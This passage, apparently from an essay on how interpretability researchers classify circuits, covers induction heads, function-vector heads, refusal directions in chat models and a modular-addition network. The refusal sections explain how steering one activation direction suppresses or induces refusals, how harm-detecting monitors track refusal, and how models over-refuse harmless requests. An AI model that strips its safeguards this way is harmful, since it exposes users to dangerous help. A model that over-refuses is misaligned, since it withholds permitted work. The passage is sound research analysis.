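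Some heads match but do the opposite of copying. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that scored well on matching but negatively on copying, and did not explain them. GPT-2 small contains *copy-suppression heads*, which lower the logit of the token they attend to and can do this for almost any token in the vocabulary. According to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), they suppress a token only if it has already appeared in the text and the residual stream confidently predicts it.

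A matching score measures only where a head attends, so this result doesn't prove that the same detector can drive opposite behaviours. If induction heads in earlier layers have already made B the leading prediction, a copy-suppression head will attend to B for that reason and get a high matching score without comparing the two A's. Some of the anti-copying heads may therefore detect a prediction rather than a repetition. McDougall and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Copy Suppression* that such heads might form to correct earlier heads that copy too readily, and propose checking whether the two kinds of head appear together in training. They also warn that the reason a head forms may differ from its main use in the finished model.

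Induction heads may not respond to repetition as such. Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald (2026), in *France or Spain or Germany or France*, studied sentences in which a repeated word is not redundant. For example, if someone might study physics in France or Spain, or maths in Germany or France, it is natural to say that they may go to "France or Spain or Germany or France". When Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, had to supply the last word of that phrase, its strongest induction heads attended to the second "France" in the earlier sentence about where the person might study. They did not do this after a control sentence that only listed the countries, although it also mentioned France twice.

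Boguraev and colleagues conclude that the heads pick out words whose context licenses a repetition. But the effect was much weaker when the earlier sentence had "France or Germany" instead of "Germany or France", which means the same thing. Heads that match on the last few words would also show this pattern, and the control sentence contained no "Germany or" for them to match. The experiment may therefore have shown ordinary prefix matching over a longer stretch of text.

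Matching and copying vary separately from head to head, but this is weak evidence for two kinds of circuit, because every attention head has both a query-key and an output-value matrix, and neither affects the model's predictions without the other.

### Two meanings of in-context learning

Whether induction heads are the source of in-context learning depends on what "in-context learning" means. Olsson and colleagues used the term to mean that a model predicts late tokens better than early ones, but most researchers use it to mean *few-shot learning*, in which a model picks up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt.

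Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with *function-vector heads* in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A function vector is a compact encoding of a task that researchers extract from the outputs of these heads while the model reads examples of the task. Adding the vector to the model's activations can make it perform the task even when the prompt contains no useful examples.

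The induction score is a head's average attention from each token in a repeated random sequence to the token that followed its first occurrence. The function-vector score is measured on prompts whose example answers have been shuffled. It is the rise in the probability of the right answer when the head's output is replaced with its average output on correct examples.

In seven of the twelve models, no head was in the top 2% for both induction and function-vector scores. In the other five, the two top-2% groups overlapped by 5–15%. The scores were still correlated. In most models, the top function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the top induction heads ranked similarly for function vectors.

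The correlation complicates ablation, since removing the best induction heads also removes some heads with high function-vector scores. Yin and Steinhardt therefore spared the top 2% of function-vector heads when they ablated induction heads, and vice versa, a method they call exclusion. In models with more than a billion parameters, losing the induction heads then hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as losing random heads. Losing the function-vector heads still hurt it badly, and the difference grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two types mattered about equally.

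The result was reversed on Olsson and colleagues' measure, the difference between early and late loss. In models above 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads affected this difference more than ablating function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models grew. Induction heads therefore look important on this measure but nearly dispensable on the other. Craver argues that a mechanism's function is part of what makes it the mechanism it is. If the same is true of circuits, the choice of measure partly determines what kind of circuit an induction head belongs to.

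Results differ again on other tasks. Doan and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to classify short strings by whether they followed a pattern, such as the alternation in "XHXH". Removing one induction head made little difference. Removing three or more cut the model's recall on patterned strings by about 75%, and by 53–63% when the patterns consisted of word categories. The researchers did not exclude function-vector heads from removal, and the model began to produce broken output as more heads were removed, so some of the damage may have been general. Still, heads that match repeated tokens could plausibly matter more for spotting alternating letters than for the average few-shot task. Induction heads are also part of the circuit that supplies "Mary" in the sentence about the bag.

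Yin and Steinhardt's comparison favours function-vector heads. They chose these heads by their effect on answers to few-shot tasks, and induction heads by where they attend on random text. Although they measured accuracy on different tasks from those used to choose the heads, heads chosen for their effect on some few-shot tasks are more likely to affect others. The induction score also doesn't measure copying, so some of the ablated "induction heads" may not have been copiers.

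Yin and Steinhardt's training results are harder to explain this way. In seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the eventual function-vector heads first had high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. They found no head that changed in the opposite direction.

They offer two conjectures. Induction may be a simpler early mechanism that helps a model learn the function-vector mechanism and is then replaced by it. This doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. Alternatively, function-vector heads may combine induction with something else, so that their induction scores fall as their attention is divided among more functions. But then function-vector heads with little induction should matter less, yet removing them greatly harms performance.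 Removing induction heads during training would test the first conjecture by showing whether function-vector heads still develop. If that conjecture is right, grouping these heads by origin will give different groups from grouping them by current function.

### Copying tokens and copying words

There may be more than one type of induction head. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd et al., 2025) distinguishes heads that copy one token at a time from heads that copy the meaning of a whole word. For example, the word "waxwing" consists of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". A head that copies the whole word should already make "ax" more likely when the model is predicting "w".

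To find such heads, the researchers ran a model on a prompt that repeated a sequence, then inserted each head's output into a run on a similar prompt without the repetition. The *concept-copying score* is the resulting rise in the probability of the word's second token. The *token-copying score* is the rise in the probability of the next token when the sequence is random. Across four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the top heads on the two lists overlapped little, and the scores did not correlate. Token heads attended to the next token, while concept heads attended to the end of the next word, where models tend to gather information about its meaning.

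Feucht and colleagues then ablated each group separately. Without the top concept heads, Llama-2-7B got worse at translating words and giving synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. Without the top token heads, it failed to copy nonsense but could still do the tasks that depend on meaning. It could copy lists of English words after either ablation, presumably because either route is enough. The other models behaved similarly, although the results for token heads in Pythia were less clear.

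Feucht and colleagues removed 32 token heads from each model and asked it to copy text. Llama-2-7B reproduced the meaning of a sentence but changed the word order and some of the wording. Llama-3-8B rewrote a short Python loop as equivalent, more compact code. The researchers compare this to deep dyslexia, a condition in which brain damage can lead someone to read "canary" as "parrot".

A few heads did both kinds of copying. The third-strongest token head in Llama-2-7B also paid considerable attention to the ends of words, and some concept heads also attended to the next token. The researchers suggest that such heads may simply copy the next "thing", whether that is a token or a word. In one of the two models whose training they followed, some of the top concept heads had started out with high token-copying scores, though this pattern was less clear in the other model.

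### When a high score means little

A head can pass the test for induction even if the model doesn't depend on that head. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tried to strengthen induction by changing the training data. They trained models with 130 million to 1 billion parameters. In some runs, they mixed short random sequences, each repeated forwards or backwards, into the ordinary text. All runs at a given model size used the same amount of computation.

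The added sequences reliably increased induction scores but did not consistently improve few-shot performance. Among the largest models, the one trained only on natural text did best on simple tasks such as picking an item from a list. Removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer hurt few-shot performance more than removing random heads did, and the models trained only on natural text had the largest relative drop. Sabry and Belz infer that training on the added sequences had spread induction over more heads, so the model relied less on any one of them.

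Fittschen and colleagues' experiments seem at first to suggest the opposite. They trained a model on English, reset every weight tied to its vocabulary, and trained it again on different English text. It learned faster than a model with random starting weights. To find out why, they transplanted only the first layer, two previous-token heads and four induction heads into an otherwise random model. After 30 million words, this model had 79% of the full advantage, compared with 37% when they used six random heads instead. A hand-built circuit that contained no information about language gave 102% of the advantage.

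These results are compatible with Sabry and Belz's, because the two studies measured different things at different stages. Fittschen and colleagues measured how well a model predicts text early in training, before the comparison model had built its own induction circuit. Most of the advantage disappeared once the comparison model had built one, between about 15 and 30 million words into training. So a circuit can matter a great deal for a while even if strengthening it later brings little benefit.

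A model may also rely less on induction heads if another mechanism does the copying. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, note that about 60% of the tokens in a widely used training corpus have already appeared in the preceding few thousand tokens. They added a small module that can point to an earlier token and output it directly. Models with the module relied on fewer induction heads, which suggests that the module took over some of the copying. Evidence that a model copies from its context is therefore not enough to show that induction heads do the copying.

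### The first two tests

Feucht and colleagues came close to manipulating token heads and concept heads each without affecting the other. Both kinds of head respond to something earlier in the text, copy it by a similar procedure and support a recognisable behaviour. They differ in the size of the unit they copy, so the boundary between them does not separate a feature circuit from an algorithmic or behavioural one. Function-vector heads also fit more than one label, because they encode a task and make the model perform it.

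Doan and colleagues found the best candidate for a detector that survives the loss of its behaviour. They studied *repetition neurons*, MLP neurons that become more active once a text starts repeating itself. Deactivating those in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B made its output less repetitive but did little harm to its recognition of patterns in the prompt. They suggest that induction heads detect the pattern and repetition neurons then enforce the repeated output. However, deactivating repetition neurons in the last layers cut recognition by up to 60%, so detection and output are not fully separate.

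Copy-suppression heads are one reason later parts of a network can partly make up for an ablation. If the ablation weakens the confident prediction that triggers these heads, they stop suppressing that prediction.

Induction heads do well as a category of their own on the test of prediction. A researcher who knows that a head is an induction head can predict that it formed in a narrow window early in training and that it probably draws on a previous-token head. The external researcher Tom Lieberum used the behavioural definition to look for induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, and found candidates mostly from the middle layers onwards. Their exact location is not predictable, though. Fittschen and colleagues trained the same randomly initialised network three times, varying the data order and the vocabulary, and no induction head appeared in the same place in all three runs. In Boyd's terms,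 the properties of induction heads cluster, and in small models researchers know the mechanism that keeps them together.

These predictions came mainly from the specific match-and-copy account, and none came from the three broader labels. The account implied that the heads would handle random tokens, before that became part of the definition, and that one-layer models would improve once their keys could shift. The label "algorithmic circuit" alone implies neither. The distinction between induction heads and function-vector heads is also predictive, because function-vector heads form later and in slightly deeper layers, but a researcher could apply all three labels to either type.

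## The refusal direction, a feature and a switch

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, so a model asked how to make a bomb will usually say it cannot help. According to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), researchers can make a chat model refuse more or less often by strengthening or weakening one direction in its residual stream.

The refusal direction seems to fit two of the three labels, feature and behavioural. Harmful requests produce activations that lie far along it, so it looks like a feature that represents harm. Changing it changes whether the model refuses, so it also looks like a switch for a behaviour. A direction has no weights of its own, so it is not a whole circuit. Earlier parts of a circuit write to it in the residual stream, and later parts read from it. If the labels name separate kinds, we still need to explain why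 one direction fits two of them. An obvious explanation is that researchers measured two things at once and gave them a single name.

### The difference between two averages

Researchers usually find such a direction by taking a *difference of means*. They run the model on harmful requests that it refuses and on harmless requests that it answers, record the activation *x* at the same layer and position each time, and subtract one average from the other:

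*r* = mean(*x* | harmful and refused) − mean(*x* | harmless and answered)

Averaging tends to cancel anything that varies within both sets, such as the length of the request, and leaves whatever differs consistently between them. Researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of *r*. They compare two such directions using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the directions point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions nearly always have a cosine close to 0, so 0.5 is a considerable overlap.

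The trouble is that the two sets differ in two respects. Suppose, as a simplification, that harmful content adds a vector *u* to the activation and that an approaching refusal adds a vector *v*. If *b* is the average for harmless requests that the model answers, the four possible groups have these averages:

| | Model answers | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | *b* | *b* + *v* |
| Harmful request | *b* + *u* | *b* + *u* + *v* |

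The usual contrast compares the bottom right with the top left, so it gives *u* + *v*. More examples make the estimate of that sum more accurate, but they don't show how much of it represents harmfulness and how much represents refusal. To separate the two, researchers need the model's mistakes, both the harmful requests it answers and the harmless ones it refuses.

Steering does not solve the problem. If a model refuses whatever it classifies as harmful, adding either *u* or *v* to a harmless request will produce a refusal. The sets may also differ in a third way, in their vocabulary. Harmful requests in a test collection tend to contain words such as "weapon" and "steal", and a difference of means would pick those up too.

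### Two positions in the prompt

A chat model receives a request inside a template, which adds a few fixed tokens after the user's last word to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the reply. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at two positions, the last token of the request and the last token of the whole prompt. The model has processed the full request by the first position, but they suspected that the refusal forms only on the fixed tokens that follow.

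Zhao and colleagues studied versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. At both the end of the request and the end of the prompt, they located one cluster of activations for refused harmful requests and another for answered harmless ones. They then checked which cluster was closer to the model's mistakes, which were the harmful requests it answered and the harmless ones it refused. Both kinds of mistake lay closer to the cluster that matched their harmfulness at the end of the request, but closer to the one that matched the model's response at the end of the prompt. When the researchers looked at neighbouring tokens, only the last token of the request separated both kinds of mistake by harmfulness in every model.

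Zhao and colleagues point out another possible explanation for the second result. Both positions might hold the same feature, harmfulness, but less accurately at the end of the prompt. A model might then refuse a harmless request because it has misclassified the request as harmful by that point.

Other studies of the mistakes are harder to fit into this picture. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that the harmless requests a model refused overlapped with the ones it answered, rather than grouping with the refusals. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared several contrasts between groups of requests in Google's chat model Gemma-2-9B-IT, at the token just before the reply. The usual direction, from answered harmless requests to refused harmful ones, was nearly perpendicular (cosine about 0.10) to the direction from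 answered harmless requests to refused harmless ones.

On the simplified account in the table, a cosine that low would mean that *v* is a small part of the usual direction, even at a position where refusal ought to dominate. But Joad and colleagues' figures suggest that the account is too simple. We can isolate *v* by comparing refused with answered requests, either among harmful requests or among harmless ones. If harm and refusal were simply added together, both comparisons would give the same direction, but the cosine between the two directions was only about 0.28. Sampling error explains some of this, since models refuse few harmless requests and directions from different splits of the harmless data agreed at only 0.77, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. Refusing a harmful request and refusing a harmless one may not be quite the same thing inside the model.

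### Asking the model whether a request is harmful

Zhao and colleagues defined the *harmfulness direction* as the difference between the harmful and harmless averages at the end of the request, and took the *refusal direction* from the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the cosine between them was only around 0.1. Yet adding either one to a harmless request made the models refuse it, so steering alone could not show that the two directions had different roles.

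Zhao and colleagues therefore devised a *reply-inversion test*, which reverses the usual pattern of negative replies to harmful requests and positive replies to harmless ones. Instead of having a user ask for a cake recipe, for example, they tell the model that the user wants to make a cake and ask whether the request could cause harm. The model has to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not, so the correct reply to a harmful request sounds like the start of a helpful answer.

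The unsteered model answered "No" for the cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For a user who wants to make a bomb, the unsteered model answered "Certainly", and either subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No".

The evidence about the harmfulness direction is more convincing than the evidence about the refusal direction. Adding the harmfulness direction to an ordinary request produces a refusal, and adding it to the question about the cake produces "Certainly". A direction that only promoted negative words could not do both, but one that makes the model treat the request as harmful could. Adding the refusal direction didn't change the answer about the cake, but this proves little by itself because the model would have said "No" anyway.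 The bomb example is more informative because the refusal direction pushed the model towards a negative word even though that word was the wrong answer. This counts against the idea that the refusal direction is a less accurate version of the harm feature.

A reader of the researchers' online summary objected to the word "refusal". The reader pointed out that the "refusal rate" in the reply-inversion test was the rate of answering "No", and a model that says "No" has answered the question. To refuse, the model would have to decline to say whether the request was harmful. If the refusal direction mostly produces "No", it doesn't produce a refusal, which perhaps undermines the claim that it controls refusal at all.

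A co-author replied that the name is "mainly a functional description". Steering along the direction makes the model decline to answer, or produce other words with a negative meaning, depending on the context. The co-author thought this might be shallower than a true refusal, because it could directly elicit the words that models learn to refuse with. The co-author considered it an interesting open question whether models have a general concept of declining to answer, or whether refusing is for them just producing those words. The reader then asked what would happen without the instruction to answer "No" or "Certainly". The co-author expected a mixture, with the model sometimes ignoring the question and declining, and sometimes still answering with something like "No".

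Later attempts to repeat the test gave mixed results. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, added a harm direction to two newer models. This reversed 33% of answers in a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B it at first reversed 23%, but in a stricter version that matched the size of the change and compared it with a random direction, it reversed none and pushed replies slightly towards "safe". There is therefore evidence that the harmfulness direction plays a causal role in several models, but it may not do so in all of them.

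### Whether harm survives without refusal

Zhao and colleagues proposed a monitor, Latent Guard, that uses the harmfulness clusters to classify a request from the model's activations at its end. It did about as well as Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained for this task. If the model represents harmfulness and refusal separately, the monitor should be most useful where the model makes mistakes about what to refuse.

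*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) rebuilt both directions by the same recipe in another model and found them less independent, with readings on the refusal direction following those on the harmfulness direction. Measured in standard deviations of ordinary harmless requests, refused requests scored 6.3 to 8.3 on the refusal direction and answered ones 2.5 to 3.1. The harmfulness direction separated the two groups in much the same way. The directions could still represent separate features, because if refusal depends on harm, their readings should usually rise and fall together. But cases where the readings diverge may be rare. *HARC* (2026) starts from the same pair of directions and trains models to couple them, which makes sense only if they aren't already fully coupled.

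A better test is whether models that hardly refuse can still detect harm. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, studied 12 models from four families, some without instruction training, some with the usual kind, and some with refusal deliberately removed. In each model, a single direction distinguished harmful from harmless requests. When found using 100 labelled examples of each type, the direction ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one about 98% of the time on average.

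So models can contain information about harm without refusing requests, although this doesn't show that they use it. The direction might also separate the requests by vocabulary. Models without instruction training are an imperfect control because, as Joad and colleagues note, earlier work found that they already refuse a fair number of requests.

### Eleven directions with nearly the same effect

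If "refusal" is one thing inside the model, it should not matter much which refusals researchers use to find it. Joad and colleagues collected eleven categories of request that a model either should not simply answer or often refuses by mistake. They fall into four groups:

- requests that raise safety or policy concerns, such as hate speech, help with crimes, and professional advice that the model is not qualified to give;
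- requests that assume abilities the model lacks, or that treat it as a human being ("Why did you hit me?");
- requests that are incomplete or have no determinate answer;
- harmless requests that sound dangerous.

For each category they computed a difference-of-means direction from 32 requests of that type and 32 harmless ones. In Gemma, the cosine between two of these directions was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular. Repeated estimates for the same category nearly always had cosines above 0.95, so sampling noise does not explain the differences. The directions formed two clusters, one for the safety and policy categories along with the harmless requests that sound dangerous, and the other for requests that were impossible, incomplete or unanswerable.

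When Joad and colleagues steered with these directions, their effects were much more similar than the directions themselves. At full strength in Gemma, every direction led the model to refuse at least 92% of the harmful requests and at least 93% of the harmless ones. The researchers describe the directions as a single control knob. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B, most of the directions were about as effective, though the one from incomplete requests was weaker in Llama and had almost no effect in Qwen.

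The similarity is partly due to how strongly the researchers steered the model. If steering makes a model refuse nearly everything, the refusal rates for different directions can't differ much. At less than a third of that strength, all eleven directions still pushed Gemma towards refusal, but the share of harmless requests it refused ranged from 38%, for the directions from impossible and incomplete requests, to 82%, for the one from unqualified advice. Weakening the safety direction left many refusals of impossible or incomplete requests in place, which also suggests that refusal has more than one component.

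The manner of the refusal changed most. Joad and colleagues took harmful requests that the unsteered models already refused, steered the models along each direction, and had another language model classify the replies. Steering Gemma along the direction derived from requests that treat it as human always led it to cite its own nature or limits. The direction derived from incomplete requests usually led it to say that it did not understand. For example, when asked how to steal money from an old lady, it replied that it was not sure what the user meant. The safety directions mostly produced talk of harm and illegality. Llama's replies differed less from one direction to another. Even when steered along the "human" direction, it cited safety or ethics more often than any other reason, though in only 48% of its refusals.

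To explain how different directions could have such similar effects, the researchers decomposed the activations with sparse autoencoders. For each category, they ranked the latents by how much more often each was active on refused harmful requests than on answered harmless ones, and kept the top thousand. In each of the three layers they examined, nearly 900 latents were on all eleven lists. They concluded that refusals share a core of latents and that each category adds a few specialised ones, such as latents for legal disclaimers. Steering with only the top ten latents for a category increased refusal, while random sets of latents had much weaker effects.

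The size of the shared core may be overstated. Most of the categories were compared against the same pool of harmless requests, so a latent could appear on most of the lists just because it has unusually low activation on that pool. A cut-off of a thousand latents is also generous, since only around 90 latents in the dictionary for Gemma's middle layer are active at any one time. Many of the shared entries may barely distinguish the two groups.

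It is also unclear what the shared core represents. Joad and colleagues had a language model label the latents from the examples that activated them most strongly, and the labels changed with the examples. One latent got a label about messages intended to harm the public when the examples came from the combined data, but a label about unsupported types of media when they came from requests that exceeded the model's abilities. The latent might represent something more general, such as a request that the model should not fulfil, or it might mix several properties, as some items in the dictionary do.

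### The wording of a refusal

The differences in wording raise the possibility that a refusal direction encodes the reason for refusing as well as the decision to refuse. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, tested this by asking Gemma to reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives a chat model. Gemma already refused these requests for a reason other than harm. When the researchers added the direction that separates harmful from neutral requests, the model mostly went on refusing, but its use of words and phrases about danger, harm and illegality rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per hundred tokens. With a random direction of the same size, the rate was between 1.13 and 2.16.

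The reverse experiment had a much smaller effect. When the researchers added the direction for questions about the model to harmful requests, phrases such as "language model" rose from 0.21 to 2.75 per hundred tokens. They infer that the harm direction encodes both the category of the request and the vocabulary of the refusal, while the other direction encodes mainly the category.

A simpler explanation is that the added direction makes the model treat a question about its system prompt as harmful. Its refusal would then mention harm even if the direction stored nothing about vocabulary. In a related experiment, Khindkar and Povarova raised the latents most closely associated with harm while the model answered ordinary questions. It refused 8 out of 50, and in one reply it called learning a language "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor". The change may have forced harm vocabulary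 onto a harmless topic, or it may have made the model treat the topic as dangerous. Zhao and colleagues' question about whether a request could cause harm would help distinguish these two possibilities. The main experiment also used only ten prompts for each measurement.

### What refusal depends on

If a model represents harm and refusal separately, one representation should feed into the other. Reblitz-Richardson studied what information refusal depends on, mainly in OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model. Its developers published versions from many stages of training, so researchers can see when each representation formed.

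The refusal direction in the finished model had a cosine of only 0.155 with its closest precursor, the difference-of-means direction for the same requests at the end of pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text). That was about twice what a comparable random direction would reach, so the precursor was weak but present. Noise in the estimates cannot explain the low cosine, because both directions were almost perfectly reproducible. Over the last part of pretraining, the precursor settled into a stable form while its cosine with the eventual refusal direction stayed between about 0.14 and 0.155, so it was not gradually turning into that direction. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo-3's refusal "gate" is largely a product of the later training that made it a chat model.

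For comparison, Reblitz-Richardson tracked a set of directions that separate morally loaded text from neutral text. They were nearly final by the end of pretraining, with a cosine of 0.999. Later training offers a fairer comparison with the refusal direction, and over that period the cosine fell to 0.757. The moral directions therefore shifted too, but they remained recognisable, while the refusal direction was mostly new.

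To find out what refusal depends on, Reblitz-Richardson used 42 pairs of similar requests, such as one for help embezzling an employer's funds and one for help managing them honestly. Reblitz-Richardson copied part of the activation from one request into the model's run on the other, then measured how far this moved the activation along the refusal direction and along a direction for moral approval or disapproval. Effects are scaled so that copying everything gives 1. The table shows the effect of copying only the components along a limited number of moral directions.

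| Moral directions copied | Effect on moral judgement | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Copying more moral content kept changing moral judgement, but refusal levelled off at about a quarter. Copying a single harm direction gave 0.33 for refusal, slightly more than copying all 16 moral directions together. Reblitz-Richardson therefore argues that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on a narrow signal of harm rather than on the model's broader moral knowledge.

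"Depends on harm" fairly describes the part that the experiment explained, but at 0.33, that direction accounts for only about a third of the effect on refusal. The difference between the judgement and refusal columns was also not statistically secure with 42 pairs, although the flat pattern for refusal appeared in both batches. OLMo-3 is also an odd model for studying refusal, since it refused only about 17% of the most clearly ill-intentioned requests in one of the tests.

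The results differed in Llama-3.1-8B, where the moral directions carried 0.85 of the effect on refusal, about as much as the 0.79 they carried for moral judgement, while the harm direction carried 0.59. Refusal in Llama seems to draw on a broad range of moral content. Interfering with Llama's refusal direction also reduced its accuracy on moral questions from 75% to 60%, whereas the same kind of intervention made almost no difference in OLMo-3. Manipulating refusal separately from moral judgement, which would support two kinds of circuit, therefore works better in OLMo-3 than in Llama. Qwen2.5-7B fell somewhere in between, but 19 pairs were too few to place it precisely.

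Results for a fourth model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, are only correlational, and they have the original problem with differences of means. At the end of the request, the model's refusal and harm directions had a cosine of 0.977. Reblitz-Richardson gives this little weight because the two directions came from overlapping sets of requests and were bound to be similar. During the model's written reasoning, the cosine was 0.49.

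### Two things run together, or a decision

One conclusion is that the refusal direction was never both a feature and a switch. The usual contrast mixed a harm feature with a refusal switch, and better experiments separated them. The reply-inversion test supports this, as do the models that can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones after they stop refusing. In OLMo-3, refusal also formed at a different stage of training from the model's moral representations. A defender of separate kinds could welcome these results, since closer study seems to have split a doubtful case into parts that each belong to one kind.

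The harmfulness direction fits that account fairly well. Adding it does make a model refuse, but any feature a network uses will affect its behaviour somewhere, and this one has different effects when the question changes. The refusal direction is harder to classify, because it may also represent something, a decision to decline. It is already present before the first word of the reply, and later layers respond to it. Zhong and Li (2026) argue in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* that a model can compute a refusal and then fail to express it, which would make the internal state more than the first stage of producing the words.

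Williams and colleagues define a representation as carrying information about something external and thereby driving appropriate behaviour. A decision is not obviously information about anything external. The refusal direction may represent a fact about the request, that it should be refused, or it may work more like an instruction. Some philosophers allow for representations that both describe and direct. But there is a risk of counting too many states as representations. If every internal state that helps cause an output represents a decision, then every behavioural circuit contains a feature by definition, and having one does not distinguish refusal from other behaviours.

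A stricter standard would require the direction to produce declining in whatever form the situation calls for. Joad and colleagues' results are partial evidence that it does. Their eleven directions have no single phrase in common, and the steered models turned requests down by citing incapacity, confusion or principle. A model that declines to answer about a name it does not recognise has another reason. But the classifier counted all of these replies as refusals, and it is debatable whether a model that says it doesn't understand a plain question about theft has decided anything. The "No" in the reply-inversion test is evidence against meeting the standard. A model that had decided not to engage should have declined to assess the cake or the bomb, unless having to answer with one of two words left it no way to decline.

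The timing of the decision also varies. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) found that in models that write out their reasoning before answering, refusal depends on that reasoning as well as on a direction. In these models, a direction measured at the end of the prompt could represent at most a provisional decision.

The evidence for separating harm from refusal is therefore better than the evidence for either account of what refusal is. A fairly simple experiment could help decide between those accounts. Researchers could tell a model to reply only with an agreed word that has no negative meaning, such as "Certainly", whenever it chooses not to help, and then add the refusal direction to harmless requests. If the direction promotes the usual words of refusal, the model should break the rule and apologise. If it represents a decision to decline, the model should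 say "Certainly" and stop.

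## Modular addition, where the representation is the method

The standard example of an algorithmic circuit comes from a small transformer trained on modular addition, which means adding numbers and keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number. The task has so few possible inputs that researchers can test the network on all of them. If feature circuits and algorithmic circuits are separate kinds, researchers should be able to separate the features from the algorithm in this network.

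Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo the prime 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised those pairs and did badly on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the remaining pairs right, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues then worked out the method it was using.

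### Adding by rotation

The network places the numbers on circles. Each circle has a frequency *k*, the whole number of turns it takes to go through all 113 numbers. The number *a* sits at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113. The network stores each position as two coordinates, cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), which are the features in this circuit.

To add *b*, the network in effect rotates the point for *a* through the angle *wb*. Rotating any point (*x*, *y*) through an angle θ moves it to (*x* cos θ − *y* sin θ, *x* sin θ + *y* cos θ). Substituting the coordinates of *a* and the angle of *b* gives the angle-addition identities:

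cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

Taking the remainder needs no extra step, because adding 113 to a number adds exactly *k* full turns and so leaves the point where it was. Finally, the network compares the result with the position of every possible answer *c*:

cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) sin(*wc*) = cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*))

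This score reaches its maximum of 1 only when *c* is the right answer.

A smaller case shows the arithmetic. To add 5 and 4 modulo 7 on a circle with *k* = 1, we space the seven numbers about 51.4° apart. That puts 5 at 257.1°, with coordinates (−0.2225, −0.9749), and 4 at 205.7°, with coordinates (−0.9010, −0.4339). The identities give

(−0.2225)(−0.9010) − (−0.9749)(−0.4339) = −0.2225

(−0.9749)(−0.9010) + (−0.2225)(−0.4339) = 0.9749

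which is the point at 102.9°, where 2 sits. And 5 + 4 is 9, which leaves a remainder of 2. The table gives the score of each candidate, first on this circle alone and then with the scores from circles of frequency 2 and 3 added in.

| Candidate answer | *k* = 1 | *k* = 1, 2 | *k* = 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
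| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |

Extra circles help because an answer close to the right one on one circle is usually further away on another. Modulo 113, the best wrong answer on a single circle would score 0.998 and the right answer 1, so a little noise could hide the difference. Nanda and colleagues' network used five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added up their scores.

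### The evidence from weights and ablations

If the network uses this method, the matrix that turns the MLP neurons' activations into logits should contain only sines and cosines of the five key frequencies, ten patterns in all. Nanda and colleagues found that these ten patterns reproduced the matrix with an error of less than 0.55% of its size. Each pattern also corresponds to a direction in the neurons' activations, and the predicted sine or cosine of *w*(*a*+*b*) accounted for over 90% of the variation along each direction.

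They then ablated single frequencies in the logits. Removing any of the five key frequencies greatly increased the loss, while removing any other frequency did not increase it. Removing everything except the key frequencies reduced the loss by 70%, but the loss was already so close to zero that this made little practical difference. The most telling ablation was in the MLP, where keeping only the ten directions halved the loss and removing only those ten raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a model would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

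These experiments support both the claims about features and the claims about the algorithm. The ten directions matter because they hold the sine and cosine of the sum, the intermediate result the method needs. Removing them leaves the circles for *a* and *b* intact earlier in the network, but the network can no longer use those circles to add.

### A different order for multiplication

Placing numbers on a circle suits addition modulo 113 because it turns addition into rotation. A network that only had to identify the larger of two numbers could place them on a line instead. An experiment with multiplication shows that the arrangement of the numbers closely follows the method the network uses.

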